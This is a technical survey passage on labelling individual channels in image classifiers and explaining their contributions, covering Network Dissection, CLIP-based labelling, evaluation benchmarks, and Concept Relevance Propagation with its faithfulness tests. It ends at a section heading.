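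A label can be good even when its IoU is low. In their 2020 study of VGG16, Bau and colleagues found a channel that matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. They used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others, and reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The network had been trained only on scene labels, with no label for airplanes. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts, sometimes with several channels matching the same one: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

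#### Checking the labels with people

The 2017 study also compared Network Dissection's labels with human descriptions, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 channels had a human description that other people accepted. Raters then looked at the 15 image patches that most activated each of these channels. They judged Network Dissection's labels descriptive for 71% of the channels and the human descriptions for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

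The labels' quality also depended on the type of concept. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), raters accepted 75% of the object labels in the last layer but only 39% of the texture labels. These percentages cover only the first direction of the test, since the raters saw no images that left the channel inactive.

There would be little reason to label individual channels if random mixtures of them matched concepts equally well. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the layer, which replaced its 256 channels with 256 weighted mixtures of them. The rotated layer carries the same information, but it matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated one and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. So the network's channels match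 nameable concepts much better than random mixtures do, even though accurate classification doesn't require them to.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's threshold and score but allowed labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Checking every possible formula would take too long, so they used a beam search. At each step, the search extends the ten best formulas found so far with further concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU.

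In the toy example, "cauliflower OR digital clock" covers 55,000 pixels, of which 21,000 are marked. Its IoU is 21,000 / 84,000 = 0.25, higher than that of either concept alone.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Allowing more than ten added little. Some increase was inevitable, because the search over formulas also includes every single concept. Even with formulas of several concepts, most of the marked area remains unexplained.

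The formulas can still correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The channel responded to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was just the best single match on the list.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 fell into three groups:

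- Fifty responded to concepts with related names, such as different kinds of tower.
- Twenty-eight responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails.
- Ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The second group shows why a formula can't determine whether a channel is polysemantic. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks as arbitrary as "cauliflower OR digital clock", and a person has to look at the images to notice that the first three have rails in common.

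### Labels without masks

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel is expensive, which limits how many a dataset can include. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids the outlines by using CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. For each image $x_i$ and each concept word $t_j$, the inner product $P_{i,j}=I_i\cdot T_j$ of their vectors measures how well they match. The method also records the channel's mean activation on every image, which gives a list $q_c$. The label is the word whose matches across the images are most similar to the channel's activations:

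$$\text{label}(c)=\arg\max_{j}\ \mathrm{sim}(t_j,\,q_c;\,P).$$

The concept list can now be much longer. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of such methods by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), describes a version that uses the 20,000 most common English words. The survey also covers MILAN, which writes a short phrase instead of choosing from a list. MILAN looks for the description $d$ that maximises $\log P(d\mid E)-\log P(d)$, where $E$ is the set of image regions that activate the channel most. The second term penalises phrases that are likely whatever the regions show.

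CLIP-Dissect compares whole images instead of using masks, so a channel that responds to snouts may get the label "dog". It also relies on CLIP to identify what each image shows, and an error there can produce a wrong label even if the channel is easy to understand.

### Predicting activations

All these methods concentrate on a channel's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect this leaves out. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. MILAN uses the 15 images that activate a channel most, and on average these accounted for 0.26% of the channel's total effect. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which accounted for 1.5%. The top 5,000 accounted for 31%.

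These percentages probably understate the importance of strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or hurt the prediction, so small random effects on thousands of images also count. But even in the last group of layers, where strong activations mattered most, the top 5,000 images accounted for only 39% of the total.

Their alternative describes a channel as a weighted sum of concepts. If $P(K\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $K$, the predicted activation is

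$$s(x)=\sum_K w_K\,P(K\mid x).$$

The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. To find the weights, the method first fits a regression that penalises large weights, so that most become zero. It then builds a short explanation by adding one concept at a time, testing the ten most promising candidates at each step. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another one would hardly improve the prediction.

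The toy channel has an activation of about 6 on cauliflowers and 4 on digital clocks, so its explanation would be "6 × cauliflower + 4 × digital clock". If a photograph has a probability of 0.1 of showing a cauliflower and 0.9 of showing a clock, the predicted activation is 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.2, whereas the label "cauliflower" alone would predict almost no response.

Real channels can behave like this. One channel in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and its explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". At lower activations it responds to animals that look like dogs, but someone who looked only at its top-activating photographs would miss this. Another channel responds to birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

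#### Scoring by simulation

A weighted sum makes numerical predictions, so Oikarinen and Weng could test it by simulation, a method that researchers had already used on language models. A second model, the simulator, reads the explanation and predicts the channel's activation on images that played no part in creating it. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations,

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\hat s(x)\,\hat a_c(x),$$

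where $D$ is the set of test images and the hats mean that both lists have been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Simulation tests both directions at once. A label that is too broad predicts responses that don't occur, and a label that is too narrow misses responses that do.

A second score is calculated by replacing the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On this score, linear explanations did more than three times as well as earlier methods. Some of that advantage comes from using up to ten concepts, while most earlier methods use one.

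Oikarinen and Weng recommend using one model to create explanations and another to test them, because errors shared by both steps would inflate the score. They used two versions of SigLIP, which may still make some of the same errors.

### Hierarchies of concepts

A channel may respond to a broad category such as "mammal" instead of a particular animal. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) looks for such channels with WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. For each concept, the method uses gradients to find the positions in a layer most related to that concept, and trains a linear classifier to separate these positions from all others. It then calculates each channel's Shapley value in that classifier.

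In VGG19, one channel had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network's training labels named only specific classes. Another channel scored highly for both "bird" and "car". The bird classifier responded to the wheels in photographs of cars.

HINT's scores measure how much a newly trained concept classifier depends on a channel, not how much the channel contributes to the original network's logits. They also use absolute values, so a channel that counts as evidence against birds can score as highly as one that counts as evidence for them. Wang and colleagues add that the method can't find concepts that are missing from the hierarchy or more specific than ImageNet's classes.

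Concept induction also uses a hierarchy, but it searches for an expression that separates images with strong activations from images with weak ones. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied it to an Inception-v3 fine-tuned on ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 dataset. They examined the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer, which each produce one value per image. For each neuron, images with at least 80% of its maximum activation formed the positive set, and images with at most 20% formed the negative set. The concepts came from a hierarchy based on Wikipedia.

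To test a label, the researchers searched for it on Google Images and confirmed it if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. For 29 of these, activations were also significantly higher on images found with the neuron's own label than on images found with other labels. An earlier study used the same procedure on a different network and dataset, and confirmed labels for 19 neurons.

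This test mainly measures whether images of a concept activate the neuron, and the results are much weaker on whether images that activate the neuron show the concept. The "crosswalk" neuron was active on 95% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others. The "fence" neuron was active on every fence image, but also on 79% of the others. If one image in 32 showed a fence, only about 4% of the images that activated this neuron would be fence images. Its median activation was higher for fence images (3.07) than for the others (1.61), so a strong response is better evidence of a fence than activity alone.

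### Grading the labels

Researchers used to test their labelling methods in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label, and the benchmark compares the channel's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the channel more than a random photograph does. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The other score, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the channel's average activations on the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

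The benchmark passed a basic check on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. For hidden channels, labels were generally worse in earlier layers. MILAN did poorly throughout and often gave vague labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are also hard for an image generator to draw.

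*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, uses generated pictures to find the label as well as test it. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method scores the concept by the network's activations on those pictures. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. It then proposes a more general concept based on the best three. In one case, the method started from "pool table", pictures of "weightlifting" activated the neuron more, and the method went on to test "physical exercise". On average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from predefined lists.

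The table compares the methods on the pooled final channels of ResNet-50. INVERT picks the concept whose images the channel best separates from other images. Describe-and-Dissect captions the image crops that activate the channel most, then summarises the captions with a language model. The correlation is between a channel's activation on each image and SigLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the label.

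| Method | AUC, Kopf and colleagues | AUC, Zaigrajew and colleagues | Correlation, Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | | |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | | 0.85 | 0.066 |
| LINE | | 0.97 | 0.081 |

LINE has the best AUC, but it searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the channel strongly, which is almost what the benchmark measures. The correlations are tiny for every method. SigLIP's errors may explain some of this, but a label with a nearly perfect AUC is evidently a poor predictor of how active the channel will be on an ordinary photograph. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. On a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, LINE had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect but a lower correlation.

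#### Testing the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why these scores can disagree. They corrupted correct labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they randomly unmarked half of the images labeled as showing the concept, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they marked random additional images until the number of marked images doubled, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

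Suppose a channel is active on exactly the 80 images labeled with its concept. If 40 of those images lose the label, a score that measures only the share of labeled images that activate the channel stays at 100%. If 80 other images gain the label instead, a score that measures only the share of activating images that are labeled also stays at 100%. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores, using vision and language models. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. On neurons with known concepts, correlation best distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones. The share of activating images that show the concept, which most human checks measure, failed the extra labels test completely.

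Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing labels test. CoSy's version of AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of the neurons, and the mean activation difference for 60%. This weakness matters most for polysemantic channels. Generated cauliflowers would activate the toy channel far more than ordinary photographs do, so "cauliflower" would get an AUC close to 1. "Digital clock" would get a similar score, and neither score would show that the channel also responds to the other concept.

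### The concept list and the probing dataset

A labelling method can only find concepts that its list, hierarchy or language model can supply. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. A related concept may pass instead, which is worse than leaving the channel without a label. The label "bullring" passed with an IoU of 0.05, just above the cut-off. In AlexNet, the method labelled one channel "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

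The choice of images can mislead even more, because it can make a wrong label look right. Without its 40 clock photographs, the toy dataset has 44 images on which the channel is active, and 38 of them show cauliflowers. The share of active images that show cauliflowers rises from 47.5% to 86%, and the IoU of "cauliflower" rises from 0.46 to 0.83. The channel hasn't changed, but no score calculated from the remaining images can reflect its response to clocks.

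Longer word lists and generated images make such gaps less likely, but they make the labels depend on other models. Kopf and colleagues note that a concept may be missing from an image generator's training data, and that generators do poorly on abstract concepts such as "white objects". A label should therefore come with the word list and images used to produce it, and a high score on one dataset is only weak evidence that the label fits other kinds of photographs.

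### One label or several

Giving a channel a single label also assumes that it responds to a single concept. Network Dissection's scores can contradict this, since "cauliflower" and "digital clock" may both pass the cut-off for the same channel, but the method reports only the best match. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic channel as an OR of several concepts, so a label that names only one is too narrow.

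Formulas and weighted sums can name the other concepts a channel responds to. LINE keeps a list of every concept it has tried, with its score, so a second concept may appear there. But its language model builds on the concepts that already score well, so a search that starts with vegetables may never reach clocks. Linear explanations try to predict the channel's activation on every image, so they are less likely to miss the clocks if the concept list and the images include them.

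More terms also make an explanation harder to use. A list of ten terms may describe one property that lacks a name, several unrelated concepts, or one concept and some noise. Even a correct list describes the channel's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show which concepts activated the channel in a particular photograph.

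## Heatmaps for single channels: Concept Relevance Propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method used in the Northern Flicker example, explains a single prediction by computing each channel's heatmap and contribution. Achtibat and colleagues adapted it from an older attribution rule, layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of one class and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a signed share, called its relevance, which then goes to the neurons below in proportion to what each of them added to its input. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ into neuron $j$, it adds $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$, and

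$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, makes the rule complete. A bias weakens conservation because it takes a share of the relevance that belongs to no channel. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, but a neuron with an output of zero has none to pass on. A channel's contribution under this rule is the sum of the relevance over its positions.

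In the toy clock classifier, the three final channels have relevances of 2.4, 1.2 and −0.5, equal to their contributions. Suppose each has a single neuron and takes its input from three channels, A, B and C. Channel 1's activation of 1.2 is the sum of 0.9 from A, 0.6 from B and −0.3 from C. These are shares of 75%, 50% and −25%, so its relevance of 2.4 splits into 1.8, 1.2 and −0.6. Channel 2's activation of 0.8 is the sum of 0.2 from A and 0.6 from B, and channel 3's activation of 0.5 is the sum of 0.1 from B and 0.4 from C.

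| | From channel 1 | From channel 2 | From channel 3 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

C has negative relevance for two reasons. It weakens channel 1, which supports "digital clock", and strengthens channel 3, which counts against it.

#### The variants used in practice

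The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 has inputs of 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, so they receive relevances of 500 and −499. The LRP-ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With a constant of 0.1, chosen large to make the effect visible, the relevances shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. They add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, so the rule is more stable but no longer conserves all the relevance.

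In ReLU networks, LRP-ε gives almost the same results as activation times gradient, and it is similarly noisy in deep networks. The LRP-z⁺ rule reduces the noise by counting only positive inputs. Under this rule, channel 1's relevance of 2.4 splits into 1.44 for A and 0.96 for B, and C gets nothing. The shares still add up to 2.4, but the result no longer shows that C weakened channel 1.

For VGG16, Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and LRP-z⁺ in every convolutional layer except the first. In the first, they divide each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, which smooths the heatmap. With this combination, negative relevance in a convolutional channel can only come from the fully connected layers.

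LRP can also give different results for two networks that compute the same function but have different structures. The researchers therefore merge batch normalisation, a rescaling step, into the neighbouring layer before applying the rules.

### One heatmap per channel

Ordinary LRP adds up the columns of the table at every layer, so its heatmap mixes the effects of all the channels. CRP keeps only the columns of chosen channels. It sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero and continues the backward pass as usual:

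$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,\mathbf 1[j\in\theta]\,R_j(x\mid\theta),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the set of chosen channels and $\mathbf 1[j\in\theta]$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to one of them and 0 otherwise. For channel 2 of the toy, this leaves 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Continuing down to the pixels produces a heatmap for channel 2 that adds up to 1.2. The heatmaps of all three channels add up to the ordinary one.

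One ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of every channel, so the user doesn't have to know in advance which channels to choose. CRP then draws heatmaps for the highest-ranked ones. The ranking can correct what the ordinary heatmap seems to show. In one example, the heatmap for "dog" was brightest around the eye, although a "fur" channel contributed more than an "eye" channel. The eye looked brighter because its relevance fell on a few pixels, while that of the fur was spread thinly over the whole animal.

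A *concept atlas* shows several channels in one picture. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, adds up each channel's heatmap within each patch, and colours the patch according to the channel with the highest sum. Dots in a second colour mark the channel with the second-highest sum. In the atlas for the Northern Flicker, the "red spot" channel had the highest sum on the head, as expected, but it also had the second-highest on the tail, where the bird has a red stripe that a viewer could easily miss.

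In another example, VGG16 correctly labelled a photograph of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", but the five most relevant channels appeared to respond to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water. None seemed to respond to the trunks. When Achtibat and colleagues set the most relevant channels for the man's skin to zero, the network's confidence in the label fell quickly.

CRP can also trace a channel's relevance back to channels in lower layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, part of the relevance of an "animal on branch" channel came from channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

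The method is fast enough for interactive use. Collecting reference images for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 from 50,000 photographs took 21 minutes on one graphics processor, and explaining a new prediction then took less than a second.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

A heatmap shows where in the image a channel's evidence lies, but people still need reference images to name the concept. Achtibat and colleagues choose the images on which the channel has the most relevance, instead of those that activate it most, and call this relevance maximisation. They score each image by the sum or maximum of the channel's relevance over all positions.

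The two choices differ because a strong activation may have no effect on the output. Suppose the only neuron above two channels with activations $u$ and $v$ computes $\max(0,\,u-v)$. On one image $u=6$ and $v=8$, so the output is 0 and $u$ has no relevance. On another image $u=3$ and $v=1$, so the output is 2 and $u$ has relevance. Ranking the images by $u$ puts the first on top, while ranking them by the relevance of $u$ puts the second on top.

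The photographs that most activated one channel in a late layer of VGG16 showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight were vehicles, such as ambulances and fire engines, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. But the three classes with the highest relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The network apparently used the coarse pattern to recognise reptile skin, and the vegetables happened to match it. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top image by relevance, an alligator, but ranked 27th for the top image by activation, an ambulance, where it accounted for 0.8% of the total absolute relevance.

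In another VGG16, the images that most activated one channel showed thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, but the images chosen by relevance mostly showed writing. This led the researchers to discover that the network was using faint watermarks on photographs as evidence for several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". Zeroing the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark lowered the network's confidence on a photograph of a safe, but it could still recognise the safe. The channel also helped the network recognise real whiskers and webs, so deleting it could make the network worse at recognising other classes.

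Relevance rankings also depended less than activation rankings on the choice between sum and maximum. For one channel, the top images were underwater and seaside scenes when ranked by summed relevance, maximum relevance or summed activation, but mostly dogs' legs with long fur when ranked by maximum activation. The classes with the highest relevance included "scuba diver" and "tiger shark", which suggests that the legs were misleading. Across the layers of VGG16, even when both methods used sums, fewer than 30% of the images chosen by activation were also chosen by relevance.

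Relevance starts from the logit, so this method tends to select photographs that the network classifies with high confidence. This bias is sensible for showing how the network normally uses a channel, but it hides what the channel does on difficult images. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets, which seems right because activation shows what a channel can respond to, while relevance shows which of those responses affect predictions.

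### Tests of faithfulness

If the relevance ranking is faithful, zeroing just a few of the top channels should sharply lower the network's confidence in its prediction. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on 250 photographs that VGG16 had classified with a probability above 50%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, zeroing the 14 most relevant channels for each photograph lowered confidence by 85%, and zeroing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started from the bottom of the ranking, they had to zero 508 channels before confidence fell by 85%.

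The second result is less impressive than it looks, because channels with negative relevance come first in that order and removing them takes away evidence against the class. The test also shows that relevance doesn't directly measure the effect of removing channels. It took the top 58 channels to account for 85% of the positive relevance, but removing 14 was enough to cut confidence by 85%.

Whole layers can also matter very little. In ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, one convolutional layer received less than 1% of the relevance on average. With all of that layer's channels set to zero, the model kept more than 80% of its original confidence, because the shortcut connections carry the signal around the layer.

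CRP showed that a network that classifies skin lesions used colourful plasters in the photographs as evidence. In a further test, the researchers copied the activations of a plaster into 160 images without one, and the score for benign moles rose more than any other on average. This confirms that the network uses plasters, but the researchers copied every channel in the region, so the test doesn't isolate the channels that CRP had singled out.

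None of these experiments compares LRP with another rule, but *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) does so on four networks that locate objects. UNet and DeepLabV3+ label every pixel (segmentation), while YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 draw boxes around objects (detection). For each of 100 random predictions, the researchers ranked the channels, set them to zero starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the score fell. Higher numbers mean a larger fall, averaged over the course of the removal and over several layers.

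| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

LRP-γ gives positive inputs extra weight without ignoring the negative ones. Activation did worst on every network. No single rule was best on all of them, and the plain gradient did better than every version of LRP on DeepLabV3+. The case for measuring contribution rather than activation is therefore much stronger than the case for LRP.

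Dreyer and colleagues recommend LRP-γ as a compromise because its explanations are also fairly short. For YOLOv6, 17.8% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance with LRP-γ, compared with 44.4% with maximum activation.

### Spotting a wrong cue

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people notice that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. They trained one version of VGG16 on photographs in which only 30 classes had a black border, which made the border a useful clue, and another on photographs in which every class had one, so that it carried no information. All the test images had borders. In the images shown for each network, cropping out the border lowered the first network's logit by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

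The 125 participants, recruited online, each saw 14 explanations from one of five methods and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be correct half the time. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based variant of class activation maps, and SHAP estimates Shapley values for regions of the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
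| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP was plainly the most useful, although participants rated it the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has understood an explanation. Even with CRP, people were better at recognising when the border mattered (89.1% correct) than when it didn't (72.6%).

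The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from splitting the heatmap by channel. The CRP group saw heatmaps for four channels, along with cropped reference images and a suggested text label for each channel, while the other groups saw a single heatmap. MILAN generated the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border would have made the task much easier. Participants also knew which cue to look for, so the study doesn't test whether they would have discovered it on their own.

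### Reliance on context

An ordinary heatmap for a segmentation or detection network often just resembles the object's outline, which the network already outputs. Dreyer and colleagues changed only the starting point of the backward pass to get a separate heatmap for each channel. For segmentation, they started with a relevance of 1 at every pixel the network assigned to the class, and for detection, with the class score of one box.

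They then calculated the share of each channel's positive relevance that fell outside the object, averaged over several images. This context score is 0 if all the relevance lies on the object and 1 if it all lies in the background. In one segmentation of a horse, the relevance of a "vertical bar" channel fell on a hurdle.

To check the scores, the researchers covered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Context scores from CRP heatmaps had correlations of 0.55 to 0.80 with these changes, depending on the network. Scores from activation maps had only slightly lower correlations, 0.50 to 0.71, but the scores themselves were much too high because a channel also responds to other objects of the same kind. A "giraffe skin" channel was active on every giraffe in the picture, including those outside the box.

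YOLOv6 relied on dogs to detect frisbees. When the researchers removed the dog from one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Zeroing the "dog" channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in photographs without one. So the reliance is usually modest, and the missed frisbee is an extreme case.

Similarly, zeroing "person" channels affected surfboard predictions more than zeroing "surfboard" channels affected person predictions. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

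### Searching a network by meaning

CRP still leaves someone to inspect hundreds of channels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate much of this work with CLIP. SemanticLens collects the images that most activate a channel, uses CRP to crop each one to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP vectors:

$$\vartheta_c=\frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{x\in E_c}\mathcal F(x),$$

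where $E_c$ is the set of cropped images for channel $c$ and $\mathcal F$ is CLIP's image encoder. On ImageNet, about 30 images were enough for the average to settle.

Since CLIP places text in the same space, a user can type a concept and find the channels whose vectors are closest to it. The same comparison can label channels from a word list or show which concepts two networks share. CRP then measures each channel's relevance to a prediction, so the user can check whether the network uses the channels they found.

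The researchers applied SemanticLens to ImageNet networks and to the classification of melanoma, a skin cancer. In the melanoma study, they compared the concepts a network used with the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors use to assess moles. Such an audit sorts channels by whether they match a valid concept, a known spurious one, or neither. The third group is useful because a test for a fixed list of concepts would miss it.

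SemanticLens, however, chooses its images by activation, so it lacks the protection that choosing them by relevance offers. If a channel's top images all show cauliflowers, a search for "digital clock" will miss the channel. If half of them show clocks and the two concepts have perpendicular vectors, the average vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so the channel ranks below purer channels in a search for either concept. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that neurons can be polysemantic, and SemanticLens includes a measure of polysemanticity.

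### From top channels to text

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, turn the main contributors to a prediction directly into text. Their method, TEXTER, works in four steps:

1. Score each neuron in a layer by integrated gradients and keep the top six.
2. Use MACO to generate a picture that maximises the sum of their activations.
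3. Translate the network's features for this picture into CLIP's space with a linear map, which they train on ImageNet photographs.
4. Choose the closest descriptions from a list of 130.

Earlier methods translated the features of the whole photograph, so they tended to describe whatever was most prominent. For a "person" prediction on one photograph, one of these methods gave "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER gave "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

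The researchers first checked whether the generated pictures preserve what the network used. They made pictures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the pictures to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but the figure rose to 99% when TEXTER used the units of a sparse autoencoder in place of the transformer's neurons. The ResNet-50 result isn't surprising, because the selected neurons are pooled final channels that add directly to the class's logit, so a picture that activates them strongly should usually get that label.

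They then compared the texts on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose images often contain several objects. With ResNet-50, TEXTER's descriptions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.227 to the generated pictures, versus 0.207 for the earlier method and 0.205 for random descriptions from the list. But TEXTER chooses its text by similarity to those same pictures, so the comparison favours it.

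The list of candidate descriptions is another weakness. A language model writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 using the photograph. Most candidates therefore describe features that ought to identify the class. If a network recognised a safe by a watermark on the photograph, TEXTER could easily return "heavy steel door". TEXTER also combines the six neurons before choosing a description, so the text doesn't show how much each one contributed.

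### The assumption that one channel carries one concept

CRP treats each channel as one concept, an assumption that Achtibat and colleagues make for simplicity and say will not hold in general. The exceptions they discuss are mainly concepts spread over several channels. In one VGG16 model, four channels looked redundant because they responded to buttons and keys. CRP showed that two of them, which responded to round buttons, supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a third, which responded to keyboard layouts, did the reverse. The fourth mattered for typewriters.

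They are less worried about channels that carry several concepts, because they read earlier studies as showing that such channels are rare in networks trained on ImageNet. That may be optimistic, since Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the channels they inspected to be polysemantic, although their network was trained on scenes.

Achtibat and colleagues reply that, where mixed channels do exist, choosing reference images by relevance narrows them to the concept in use. This excludes images that activate the channel without affecting the prediction, and the user can also rank images by relevance to one class. One channel's relevance-chosen images included a confusing variety of objects until the researchers sorted them by class. They could then see from the sets for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen" that the channel responded to red.

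The reply only partly works. In the channel that responded to cars and coarse patterns, ranking by relevance removed the vegetables but left limousines beside alligators. Ranking by class should separate those two if the layers above process them differently. For example, a photograph of a cauliflower probably doesn't activate later neurons that detect clocks, so little relevance for "digital clock" can reach the mixed channel below them.

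At the last layer there are no such neurons. The toy channel's relevance for "digital clock" is 1.5 times its activation on every photograph, so ranking by relevance to that class gives the same order as ranking by activation, with the cauliflowers first. To see the clocks, the user must also restrict the search to photographs of clocks. Even then, the channel has one relevance score for both concepts. A later method, PURE, addresses this problem by splitting the channel according to its inputs.

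## From channel to concept: when the step holds

An explanation such as "the cauliflower contributed 1.2" joins a calculation to a label. Written out, the argument behind it is:

1. Channel *c* contributed *r* to this score.
2. Channel *c* stands for concept *K*.
3. So *K* contributed *r* to this score.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first statement is about one photograph, while the second is about the channel's behaviour over a whole dataset. Something other than *K* may have activated the channel this time. To make the argument valid, we have to add three premises:

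- *K* activated the channel on this photograph.
- Nothing else on this photograph activated it.
- No other channel responded to *K*.

Let $s_{c,K}$ be the share of channel $c$'s activation that is due to concept $K$ on the photograph. The concept's contribution is then

$$C_K=\sum_c s_{c,K}\,r_c.$$

The first two added premises set the share to 1 in the channel of interest, and the third sets it to 0 in all the others. $C_K$ is guaranteed to equal that channel's $r$ only when all three premises hold.

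### Testing the premises on the toy classifier

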